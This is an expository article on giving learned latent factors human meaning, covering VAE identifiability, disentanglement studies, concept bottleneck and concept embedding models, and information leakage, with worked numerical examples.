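# Using concept labels, environments and interventions to give learned factors human meaning

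## Why fitting the data does not fix what a learned factor means

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, into a short list of numbers describing them. Many of its models assume that a few latent factors produced the data. Nobody measured these variables, so the model has to infer them. Researchers hope that the inferred factors will match concepts, meaning properties that people name and judge, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the sentiment of a sentence. A person could then read a model's internal state, check it and correct it. However, a model can fit its data perfectly with factors that match no concept.

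Suppose each image in a collection shows one object, and the objects differ only in size and brightness. The true latent factors are z₁ (size) and z₂ (brightness), both standardised so that 0 is average. An unknown mixing function f turns each pair of values into an image x = f(z₁, z₂) with thousands of pixels. The learner has only the images and must work out both the factors and the function.

### Variational autoencoders and causal graphs

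The usual tool for this job is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural-network model with three components. The prior p(z) is the distribution the model assumes for the factors before it is given an image, normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. The decoder p(x|z) is a network that maps factor values to images, and so models the mixing function. The encoder q(z|x) is a second network that takes an image and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the factor values that could have produced it. Researchers generally take the mean of that Gaussian as the learned factors.

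Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the images. That requires a sum over all possible factor values, which is rarely feasible, so training maximises a lower bound instead. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write its right-hand side out as follows:

log p(x) ≥ E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

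Neither term in the formula includes size or brightness. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the encoder's factors. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

An independent prior also assumes that size has no effect on brightness. When factors influence one another, researchers draw a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. If the objects are lamps and larger lamps hold stronger bulbs, the graph has an arrow from size to brightness. The corresponding equations are z₁ = h₁(n₁) for size and z₂ = h₂(z₁, n₂) for brightness, where n₁ and n₂ are independent disturbances. Swapping a lamp for a larger one changes the brightness, but turning a dimmer doesn't change the size. Predicting the results of such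 changes requires the graph as well as the factors.

### Identifiability and the rotation example

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) states this condition as p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) ⇒ θ = θ′. Since θ covers both the prior and the decoder, an identifiable model that fit the images perfectly would also give the right factors for each image.

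Learned factors don't need to be strictly unique, since it doesn't matter whether size is the first factor or the second, or whether it is in inches or centimetres. Theorems therefore establish identifiability up to a stated class of changes, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard classes. The strictest allows only reordering and rescaling. A looser class also allows an invertible function to be applied to each factor separately. Both preserve disentanglement, which means that each learned factor responds to only one true factor. The affine class allows any invertible linear mixture of the factors plus a shift, so disentanglement can be lost entirely.

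Now let size and brightness be independent standard Gaussians, and define two new factors:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u and v are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. So (u, v) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂), and the prior fits both equally well. Because z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, the decoder g(u, v) = f((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2) produces the same image as f(z₁, z₂) for every object.

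An object one standard deviation larger and brighter than average has the true factors (1, 1) and the new factors (u, v) = (1.41, 0). Raising u alone makes an object larger and brighter, while raising v alone makes it larger and dimmer. No one would choose u and v to describe what varies in the pictures, yet the two models assign every image the same probability. Neither more images nor a bigger network would distinguish them. Turning the axes by any angle other than 45 degrees gives another model with the same fit.

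Statisticians encountered this problem long before deep learning. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) trace it to factor analysis, where the data cannot determine the orthogonal rotation of the factors. If the mixing function is linear, non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity, which is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. But images do not change linearly with an object's size, and non-Gaussian factors do not remove the ambiguity when the mixing is nonlinear.

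### Two scores for recovery: MCC and R²

When researchers generate the images themselves, they know the true factors and can score what a model learned. The commonest score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). As *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it, one computes the absolute correlation between every true factor zᵢ and every learned factor ẑⱼ, finds the one-to-one matching π with the largest total, and averages over the d matched pairs:

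MCC = (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

Because of the matching, the order of the learned factors does not affect the score, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of a true factor's variance accounted for by a regression that predicts it from all the learned factors together. For a true factor z, R² = 1 − Var(z − prediction)/Var(z).

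In the rotation example, every correlation between a true factor and u or v has absolute value 1/√2, so MCC is about 0.71. A linear regression on u and v recovers size exactly, so R² is 1. A high R² therefore shows that the learned factors together contain the information about size, but it does not show that any one of them is size.

Joshi and colleagues exposed weaknesses in MCC by constructing learned factors artificially instead of training a model. If the true factors correlate strongly, MCC can approach 1 for factors that remain mixed. For example, if the learned factors are the mixtures 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ of size and brightness, MCC is 0.89 when size and brightness are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Small samples also inflate the score. With two samples for each learned factor, noise reached an MCC of 0.83 because the matching step selects the highest chance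 correlations. R² stayed near zero for noise.

The true factors of real photographs are unknown, so researchers compute MCC between two training runs that started from different random values, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. This measures stability, so two runs that both converge to u and v would score 1.

### The general impossibility results

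Rotating a round Gaussian distribution mixes its factors but leaves the distribution unchanged. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix each factor with all the others and leave the joint distribution unchanged.

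The proof reuses the rotation from the previous example. Applying each factor's own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and applying the inverse Gaussian cumulative distribution function then makes it a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian factors are multiplied by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and then the first two steps are reversed. For example, if size and brightness are both uniform between 0 and 1 and an object has the values (0.84, 0.84), the Gaussian step gives about (1, 1), the rotation gives (1.41, 0), and reversing the Gaussian step gives (0.92, 0.50). The new factors are again uniform and independent, but each one depends on both size and brightness.

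In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to construct, for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, a function of both that is independent of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable, such as a single pixel in the image collection, could count as one of the true components if independence were the only test. Khemakhem and colleagues use the same construction to cover factors that depend on one another. They turn the factors into independent Gaussians, rotate them and invert the construction, which yields a different set of factors with the original distribution. Knowing how size and brightness correlate in the lamps is therefore not enough to identify the true factors.

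The data can also leave unclear how much of the variation comes from the factors. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with two possible observations, each occurring half the time. In the first model, a concept is present in three quarters of cases and produces the first observation with probability two thirds; when it is absent, the second observation always follows. In the second model, two concepts occur equally often and each always produces its own observation. Both models give the same distribution of observations, but seeing the second observation identifies the concept only in the second model.

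All these results concern examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution, with a mixing function restricted only to be smooth and invertible. Hyvärinen, in the annotated list *Publications*, notes that the 1999 paper dealt with data without temporal structure, and that it already proposed an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Experiments were needed to find out whether the methods of the time did so.

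### What 12,000 trained models showed

By 2018 several variants of the VAE aimed at disentanglement without labels. The best known, the β-VAE, multiplies the divergence term of the training bound by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the factors harder towards the independent prior. Others directly penalise statistical dependence between the factors. The rotation example gave reason to doubt that these methods would work, because u and v are as independent as size and brightness.

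Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six such methods on seven image data sets, with six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. The images showed simple shapes, cars, toys and coloured 3D scenes. Their factors were known, so the researchers could apply six disentanglement scores.

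The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over data sets and scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

A user could not reliably recognise the lucky runs from reconstruction error, the training bound or other quantities that need no labels. The team also tried borrowing settings from data sets where labels exist. They selected the setting with the best score on one seed, then compared a new model trained with it against a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and with the same score, the borrowed setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly drawn data set, and to 54.9%, barely above chance, when the score was also different.

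The researchers fixed the six penalty strengths in advance and used one network architecture throughout, so a particular method might have done better with more tuning. But tuning for disentanglement requires labels, which these methods were supposed to do without. Locatello and colleagues later extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, including real images of a robotic arm, and came to the same conclusions. The results cover only one generation of VAEs. The spread across seeds is what one would expect if the training objective does not favor one set of axes over another, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

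### Can restrictions on the model replace extra data?

The impossibility theorems allow mixing functions that may be far wilder than anything in nature, and sensible restrictions can rule out false solutions. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) shows this under two main assumptions. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians, so the factor values form bell-shaped clusters, whose number need not be known. The decoder is piecewise affine, as in ReLU networks, meaning that it is linear plus a constant within each region of factor space. If the decoder also satisfies a mild condition that limits how many factor values can share an image, the distribution of the factors is identifiable up to an affine map.

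If the factors are known only up to an affine map, u and v are still possible. Kivva and colleagues narrow the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifts by also assuming that the factors are independent within each cluster and that, for some pair of clusters, the ratio of variances differs from factor to factor. Suppose the images contain pebbles, whose size and brightness both have variance 1, and lamps, whose size has variance 4 and brightness variance 9. Among the pebbles, u and v are uncorrelated, as before. Among the lamps, their covariance is (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, so they are not independent within that cluster and the model excludes them. The clusters serve the same purpose as a recorded label for "pebble" or "lamp", but the model has to discover them.

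The benefit disappears without clusters. The standard VAE has a single Gaussian as its prior, so the theory still allows its factors to be rotated arbitrarily. Kivva and colleagues also give counterexamples in which identifiability fails when either main assumption is dropped. When they trained a VAE with a mixture prior ten times on handwritten digits, the runs agreed with an MCC of about 0.7 on a strict version of the score and 0.91 or more on a weaker one. The learned factors were therefore considerably stable across runs, but well short of identical. The guarantee also applies to exact maximum likelihood, whereas a VAE maximises only a bound on the likelihood. Finally, the piecewise affine form describes the network people train, and the process that produces real images may not have that form.

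A more recent proposal, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026), requires that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions, so that (∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0. With a further regularity condition, the paper proves that the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. This holds even for dependent factors, provided that every combination of factor values can occur. The paper also cites work showing that VAE training implicitly favours such solutions, which may help explain why VAEs sometimes separate factors on simple data. For independent factors, the theorem allows at most one to be Gaussian, so it does not cover the original rotation example. In that example, if size and brightness change the pixels in perpendicular directions and equally strongly, u and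 v do too, so both pairs meet the requirement.

A more basic difficulty is that a learner that requires its factors to have perpendicular effects on the image could settle on a unique answer and still miss the concept people call brightness. In the running example of a bright disc on a black background, enlarging the disc lights up pixels at its rim, and raising its brightness lights up those pixels further, so the two effects overlap and are not perpendicular. Size and total light do meet the requirement, if total light is measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values, so the learner could settle on that pair instead.

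Restrictions can make the factors unique, but each restriction assumes something about how the data arose, and unique factors may still not match human concepts. Most work therefore adds observations from outside the images. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) still describes auxiliary or conditioning information as a central way to restore identifiability, an approach used in the identifiable VAE of Khemakhem and colleagues.

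Researchers use four kinds of extra information. Concept labels mark whether, or how strongly, a concept such as "large" is present in an image. Environment records identify the condition under which each image was collected, such as the factory where the object was made. A learner can then use shifts in the factors between conditions while the mixing function stays the same. Pairs are related examples known to share some factors, such as two photographs of the same object in different light. Interventions change how one or more factors arise, as when an experimenter sets the brightness of every lamp at random, and the resulting images show the effects.

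## Training factors to predict concept labels

The most direct way to tie a learned factor to a concept is to label the concept in the training examples and penalise the model when the factor fails to predict the label. Suppose someone marks every object in the running example as larger or smaller than average. The sign of the true size factor z₁ always matches this label. The rotated factor u has an axis 45 degrees from that of z₁, so its sign is wrong for 45/180, or a quarter, of the objects. The images alone could not distinguish the two models, but a penalty for wrong predictions favours the one that contains size.

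### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two steps. A network g takes the input x, such as a photograph, and outputs k numbers ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. A second and usually much smaller network f, the task layer, turns those numbers into the final prediction ŷ = f(ĉ), such as a species. Since f has no other input, x can affect the final prediction only through the k concept values.

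Researchers tried designs of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but neural networks trained to predict the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of an existing network to k units, one per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept label.

Every training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and a task label y. The two losses are

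L_concept = Σⱼ ℓ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) and L_task = ℓ(f(g(x)), y)

where ℓ measures the error of a single prediction. For a concept that is either present (c = 1) or absent (c = 0), ℓ is normally the cross-entropy −c log ĉ − (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ). It is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. For graded quantities, ℓ is usually the squared difference.

Take a model that has to decide whether a photograph shows a raven, using three concepts: black plumage (ĉ₁), a large body (ĉ₂) and a wedge-shaped tail (ĉ₃). Its task layer is linear and computes the score

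s = 2ĉ₁ + 3ĉ₂ + 3ĉ₃ − 6

which the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts into a probability. The photograph does show a raven, but its tail is in shadow and the network outputs (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). The score is 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.6 − 6 = −1.2, so the probability of a raven is only 0.23. All three concepts are in fact present, so the concept loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 1.61 = 1.94, most of it due to the tail. The task loss is −log 0.23, or about 1.46.

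In concept correction, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time, and the task layer recomputes its output. For example, a birdwatcher who recognises the tail can set ĉ₃ to 1. This raises the score by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, from −1.2 to 1.2, and the probability of a raven from 0.23 to 0.77. Correcting the plumage from 0.9 to 1 instead would raise the score by only 0.2 and the probability to 0.27. With a linear task layer, a correction changes the score by the concept's weight times the size of the error.

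### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. The independent scheme fits the two networks separately, with the true concept labels as the input to the task layer:

ĝ = argmin_g Σ ℓ(g(x), c) and f̂ = argmin_f Σ ℓ(f(c), y)

The sequential scheme trains ĝ in the same way, then fits the task layer using ĝ's predictions as inputs, f̂ = argmin_f Σ ℓ(f(ĝ(x)), y). The joint scheme trains both networks at once by minimising L_task + λL_concept, where λ weights the concept loss.

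These choices affect which concept values the task layer is trained on. Under independent training it receives only true values, such as 0 and 1, but at test time it receives predicted values like 0.2. Under sequential training it can adapt to the typical errors of g. Joint training can also change g's concept values to suit the task. In the raven example, the joint loss is 3.40 when λ = 1, and concepts make up more than half of it. When λ = 0.01, the loss is 1.48 and concepts contribute 0.02, so predicting the tail correctly barely reduces the loss unless it helps to identify the species. When λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network whose units need not match any concept.

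### Bird photographs and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first was to predict the severity of osteoarthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3, in each of 36,369 knee X-rays. Its ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, came from radiologists' readings of each knee. The second was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) for the knee task and the share of wrong answers for the bird task.

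| Model | Knee severity (RMSE) | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept error is that of a linear classifier fitted to its internal activations after training. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the bird task, the best bottleneck version made 2.4 percentage points more errors than the ordinary network. The ordinary network also had a layer of 112 units, so the layer's narrowness does not explain the gap. A network trained to predict the concepts as a side output, without routing its answer through them, had the lowest error rate, 16.2%. The labels therefore helped, and the extra errors came from making the species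 prediction depend only on the predicted concepts.

The bird labels were also unusually consistent. Each photograph had been labelled by a single crowdworker, and workers often disagreed about distinctions such as red and reddish-brown bellies, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species and gave all its birds the same labels. This removes noise, but it also makes every concept a fixed property of the species the model has to predict. The X-ray labels, by contrast, could differ between two knees of the same severity.

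Concept labels can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. The sequential model matched the ordinary network on the knees with about a quarter of the data. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear version of the problem to see when this should happen. With k concepts and d input variables, and with noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the target, they compared the excess error of an independent bottleneck with that of a direct regression. As the training set grows, the ratio of the two is at most

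((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If there are a hundred inputs per concept and the target has nine times the noise variance of the concepts, the bottleneck's excess error is at most about 11% of the direct model's. If the target and concepts are equally noisy, the bound rises to about 50%.

In a further test, the team pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept like "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and a bottleneck model is less likely to associate it with one of them. Concepts that each appeared against only one background would not provide this benefit.

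### How much correction helps

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues took the true concept values from the data set. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They used separate validation data to choose the order of corrections, starting with the concept that helped most. For birds, they corrected groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. The bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

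The independent model had the lowest error once all concepts were corrected, because its task layer had trained on true values. Without any correction, it did slightly worse than the others. For a knee model trained jointly with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. The model's units no longer closely matched the concepts, so the true values were not the inputs its task layer had learned to use. A linear task layer for the knees also made correction less effective, even though accuracy before correction was about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Good task and concept accuracy therefore do not guarantee that a model will respond well to correction.

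Correcting a predicted concept changes only a value inside the model. Suppose severe knee arthritis tends to come with swelling, but swelling does not cause it. Correcting a wrong prediction of "swelling" can make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate, but treating the swelling would not make the arthritis less severe. Concept labels do not supply the causal graph needed to predict the effect of a treatment.

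### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A bottleneck can only be as accurate as its concepts allow. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example from clothing images, where the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three are equally common and the model has no concept that separates them, it can't classify more than a third of these garments correctly, however well it predicts "tops".

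When the labelled concepts leave out information the task needs, a model can carry it in a side channel, meaning extra units without labels. But a side channel can also carry information about the labelled concepts, so correcting a labelled unit may change the prediction little. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that bottlenecks with unlabelled units were often as accurate as networks without concepts, but that corrections had little effect on their predictions.

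Their own design, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a pair of vectors instead of a single number. For each image, the network computes a vector cᵢ⁺ for the case that concept i is present and a vector cᵢ⁻ for the case that it is absent. It also predicts the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)cᵢ⁻

The training loss is the same weighted sum of task and concept losses as in joint training. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a concept that is present, a correction replaces 0.1cᵢ⁺ + 0.9cᵢ⁻ with cᵢ⁺ alone. To prepare the task layer for such corrections, training replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time. In those cases, the task loss adjusts only the vector for the correct state.

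Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested an incomplete list of concepts on photographs of faces. Each of the 256 classes was a combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, but the models received concept labels for only six, so even perfect predictions of those six would leave four possible classes. A standard bottleneck classified 25.1% of faces correctly, a network without concepts 26.8% and the concept embedding model 30.6%. On the birds, with all 112 concepts, their accuracies were 73.0%, 73.4% and 77.1%. With only 28 randomly chosen bird concepts, the concept embedding model still reached 76.8%. These bird results are not directly comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, who used a different image network.

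Corrections also worked, and on the faces they helped the concept embedding model more than the standard bottleneck. On the birds, where the concept list was complete, standard bottlenecks tended to gain more from correct values but lost accuracy faster when the simulated expert made mistakes.

One of the synthetic tests suggests where the extra accuracy comes from. The task was to tell whether exactly one of two concepts was true. No linear layer can compute this from two true-or-false values, and standard bottlenecks scored 51%, about chance. The concept embedding model also had a linear task layer but scored 99%, so its vectors must have contained more than the truth of each concept, for instance how the two combined. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, conclude from their own measurements that such additional information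 is the main source of these models' accuracy. They think the design favours accuracy over interpretability, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had presented it as a way to overcome the trade-off between the two. The synthetic result supports Parisini and colleagues, since a person who saw only the two concept probabilities could not work out how the linear layer produced its answer.

Kalampalikis and colleagues again allow a side channel but restrict it. Their model splits the image representation into a concept part and a remainder, and regularises the remainder so that predictions rely on concepts where possible. The designer also specifies which concepts may influence which classes, so that "T-shirt" can depend on "tops" but not on concepts about shoes. The model matched the accuracy of unrestricted networks when concepts were missing. Since high accuracy no longer shows that a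 prediction came from the concepts, they add a separate measure of how much each model relies on its side channel.

### Labels in generative models

Classifiers can ignore most of an image, but a VAE has to rebuild all of it. Its concept loss therefore supplements the usual training bound instead of replacing it. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, train their models to maximise, in effect,

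training bound − βR − γL_label

where R is one of the disentanglement penalties from the earlier unsupervised methods, β and γ are weights, and

L_label = −Σᵢ [zᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x)) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ(x)))]

Here rᵢ(x) is the encoder's mean for factor i, and zᵢ is the label, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy also works for graded values. For an object at 0.7 of the size range, for example, the size term is smallest when σ(rᵢ(x)) = 0.7. L_label uses only the labelled images, while the other two terms use all images.

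The team trained more than 52,000 models on four image data sets with known factors, using either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labels covered only 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set, but they were enough to identify good runs among models trained without labels, which had been the main obstacle in the 12,000-model study. Adding the label term to training usually gave even better results. With 100 labels, a model trained this way scored best in 70.5% of comparisons, each on a randomly drawn data set and disentanglement score. Training on the labelled images alone gave worse results than also using the unlabelled ones.

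Imprecise labels still helped. Models trained with the label term won 64.8% of comparisons when the labels had at most five levels, and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors reduced the advantage more. The models won 50.0% of comparisons with 100 such labels, which is no advantage, and 62.6% with 1,000. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors roughly over labelling a few exactly. That is possible when a simulator has produced the images and the full list of factors is known, but nobody can write such a list for real photographs.

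*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by adding an unlabelled channel for everything the labels omit. An image of a face might have labels for hair colour and smiling, and the unlabelled channel would carry the background and the shape of the nose. Each labelled concept has a pair of vectors, as in a concept embedding model, and setting its probability to 1 turns the concept on in the generated image. In a VAE, these vectors form the first layer of the decoder. The team also added them to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps.

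The training loss is L_task + αL_concept + βL_orth, where L_task is the generative model's usual loss. L_orth is the average of |cos(wᵢ, w_u)| over the concepts, where wᵢ is the vector for concept i and w_u is the unlabelled vector. This term is meant to stop the unlabelled channel from duplicating the concepts, but perpendicular vectors can still contain the same information. For example, if t measures how broadly a person smiles, the vectors (t, 0) and (0, t) are always perpendicular, and either one determines t.

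To measure control, Ismail and colleagues generated images in which a classifier did not detect a given concept, turned the concept on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. On faces with eight concepts, their GAN succeeded in 25.6% of cases, compared with 9.2% for the better of two standard GANs that take the desired attributes as input. With 40 concepts, it succeeded in 23.1% of cases, while neither standard GAN exceeded 3%. These relative gains are large, but about three quarters of the attempts still failed. Adding the concept layer hardly changed image quality.

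Removing the GAN's concept loss reduced success on the eight concepts to 11.0%. Removing the orthogonality loss instead reduced it to 19.9%, and removing the unlabelled channel reduced it to 16.5%. Without that channel, image quality also became much worse, as one would expect if eight attributes have to describe an entire face.

All these models need concept labels for their training images and a generator trained from scratch. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two less demanding methods that add the bottleneck to a generator after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the division into known and unknown concepts to a language model with eight billion parameters.

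### What an accurate label prediction leaves open

If a factor predicts its label well on new examples, a person can infer the concept from the factor, at least for data like those in the test. But the factor may also contain other information. In the running example, the factor z₁e^(z₂) always has the same sign as z₁, so it correctly sorts every object into larger or smaller than average. Its magnitude also varies with brightness, and a later layer can use that variation. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Labels that gave exact sizes would rule this factor out, but most concept labels only record whether something is present.

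A factor can also predict the right label for the wrong reason. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, point out that a unit labelled "has stripes" may respond to the background in which striped animals usually appear. If the test photographs have the same backgrounds, its concept accuracy will still be high. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the concept predictions depended on parts of the input that did not correspond to anything meaningful.

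Colamonaco and colleagues build the visual evidence for each concept into the model. A segmentation network cuts each image into parts, and the model matches each part to a learned example patch, called a prototype, and gives it that prototype's concepts. A user can look at all the prototypes listed under "grey hair", relabel those that show something else and delete those that show only background. A single correction can also repair several concepts, because it excludes every prototype that conflicts with the corrected value. The models were about as accurate as other recent concept bottlenecks, but they need a segmentation network that can isolate the relevant parts of the image.

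## When a labelled factor carries other information

Suppose a classifier has to tell ravens from crows using a single concept, black plumage. Every bird in the data is black, so the true concept value is always 1 and can't distinguish the species. But the concept network outputs a probability, and training might leave it at 0.74 for every raven and 0.71 for every crow. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. A task layer with the score s = 100(ĉ − 0.725) then puts the probability of a raven at σ(1.5) = 0.82 for ravens and σ(−1.5) = 0.18 for crows, and so uses the small difference in ĉ to classify every bird correctly.

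The concept loss barely penalizes this. It is 0.30 for an output of 0.74 and 0.34 for 0.71, whereas telling the species apart lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.20. When a birdwatcher corrects black plumage to its true value of 1, the score rises to 27.5, so the model becomes almost certain that every crow is a raven.

### Defining leakage with mutual information

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, I(A;B), the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), where the entropy H(B) is the uncertainty about B and H(B|A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning A. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

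*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the learned value of a concept contains more information about the answer to the task than the true value does. Formally, I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), where Ĉᵢ is the learned value of concept i, Cᵢ the true value and Y the answer. If ravens and crows are equally common, the true plumage value contains 0 bits of information about the species and the learned value contains 1 bit.

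Leakage between concepts occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning that the value learned for one concept contains more information about another concept than the first concept's true label does. Suppose cows appear in half the photographs in a collection, mountains appear in half, and the two labels agree 80% of the time. Each label then contains 0.28 bits of information about the other, because cows and mountains tend to appear together in these photographs. If a network has learned to recognise cows partly by the mountains behind them, its "cow" output might agree with the mountain label 95% of the time. The output would then contain 0.71 bits of information about the mountain label, and the excess over 0.28 is leakage.

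### The first experiments

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues retrained Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray models with one concept at a time. A model with a single concept should not predict the severity of arthritis much better than the concept's true value does. Predicting severity from one concept's true value gave an error (RMSE) of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, but jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The best of these nearly matched the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts, although the true value of its one concept gave an error of 0.80. Independently trained models had errors close to those from the true values, so the researchers suspected that joint training was responsible and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

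Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from its two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

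This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also reflects where the image lies among the others. The output for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information in the same way.

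### Measuring it

A model can have leakage even when it predicts every concept and task answer correctly. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic 3D scenes, with concept-loss weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01, and both reached this perfect accuracy. The researchers then set all the concepts to their true values, which should have changed nothing. Task accuracy stayed perfect for λ = 0.1 but fell to about 33% for λ = 0.01.

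Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)]/H(Y))

and the model's score is the average over concepts. An interconcept score, ICL, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of learned values and pairs of true ones. Parisini and colleagues checked both scores against the accuracy that models lost to leakage once all concepts were correct. Across eight data settings, including bird photographs and images of skin lesions, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 for CTL and between 0.41 and 0.86 for ICL. An older score based on training extra networks did worse in most settings.

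Because CTL takes one concept at a time, it does not show whether the extra information belongs to another labelled concept or to something without a label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, isolate the unlabelled part with

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

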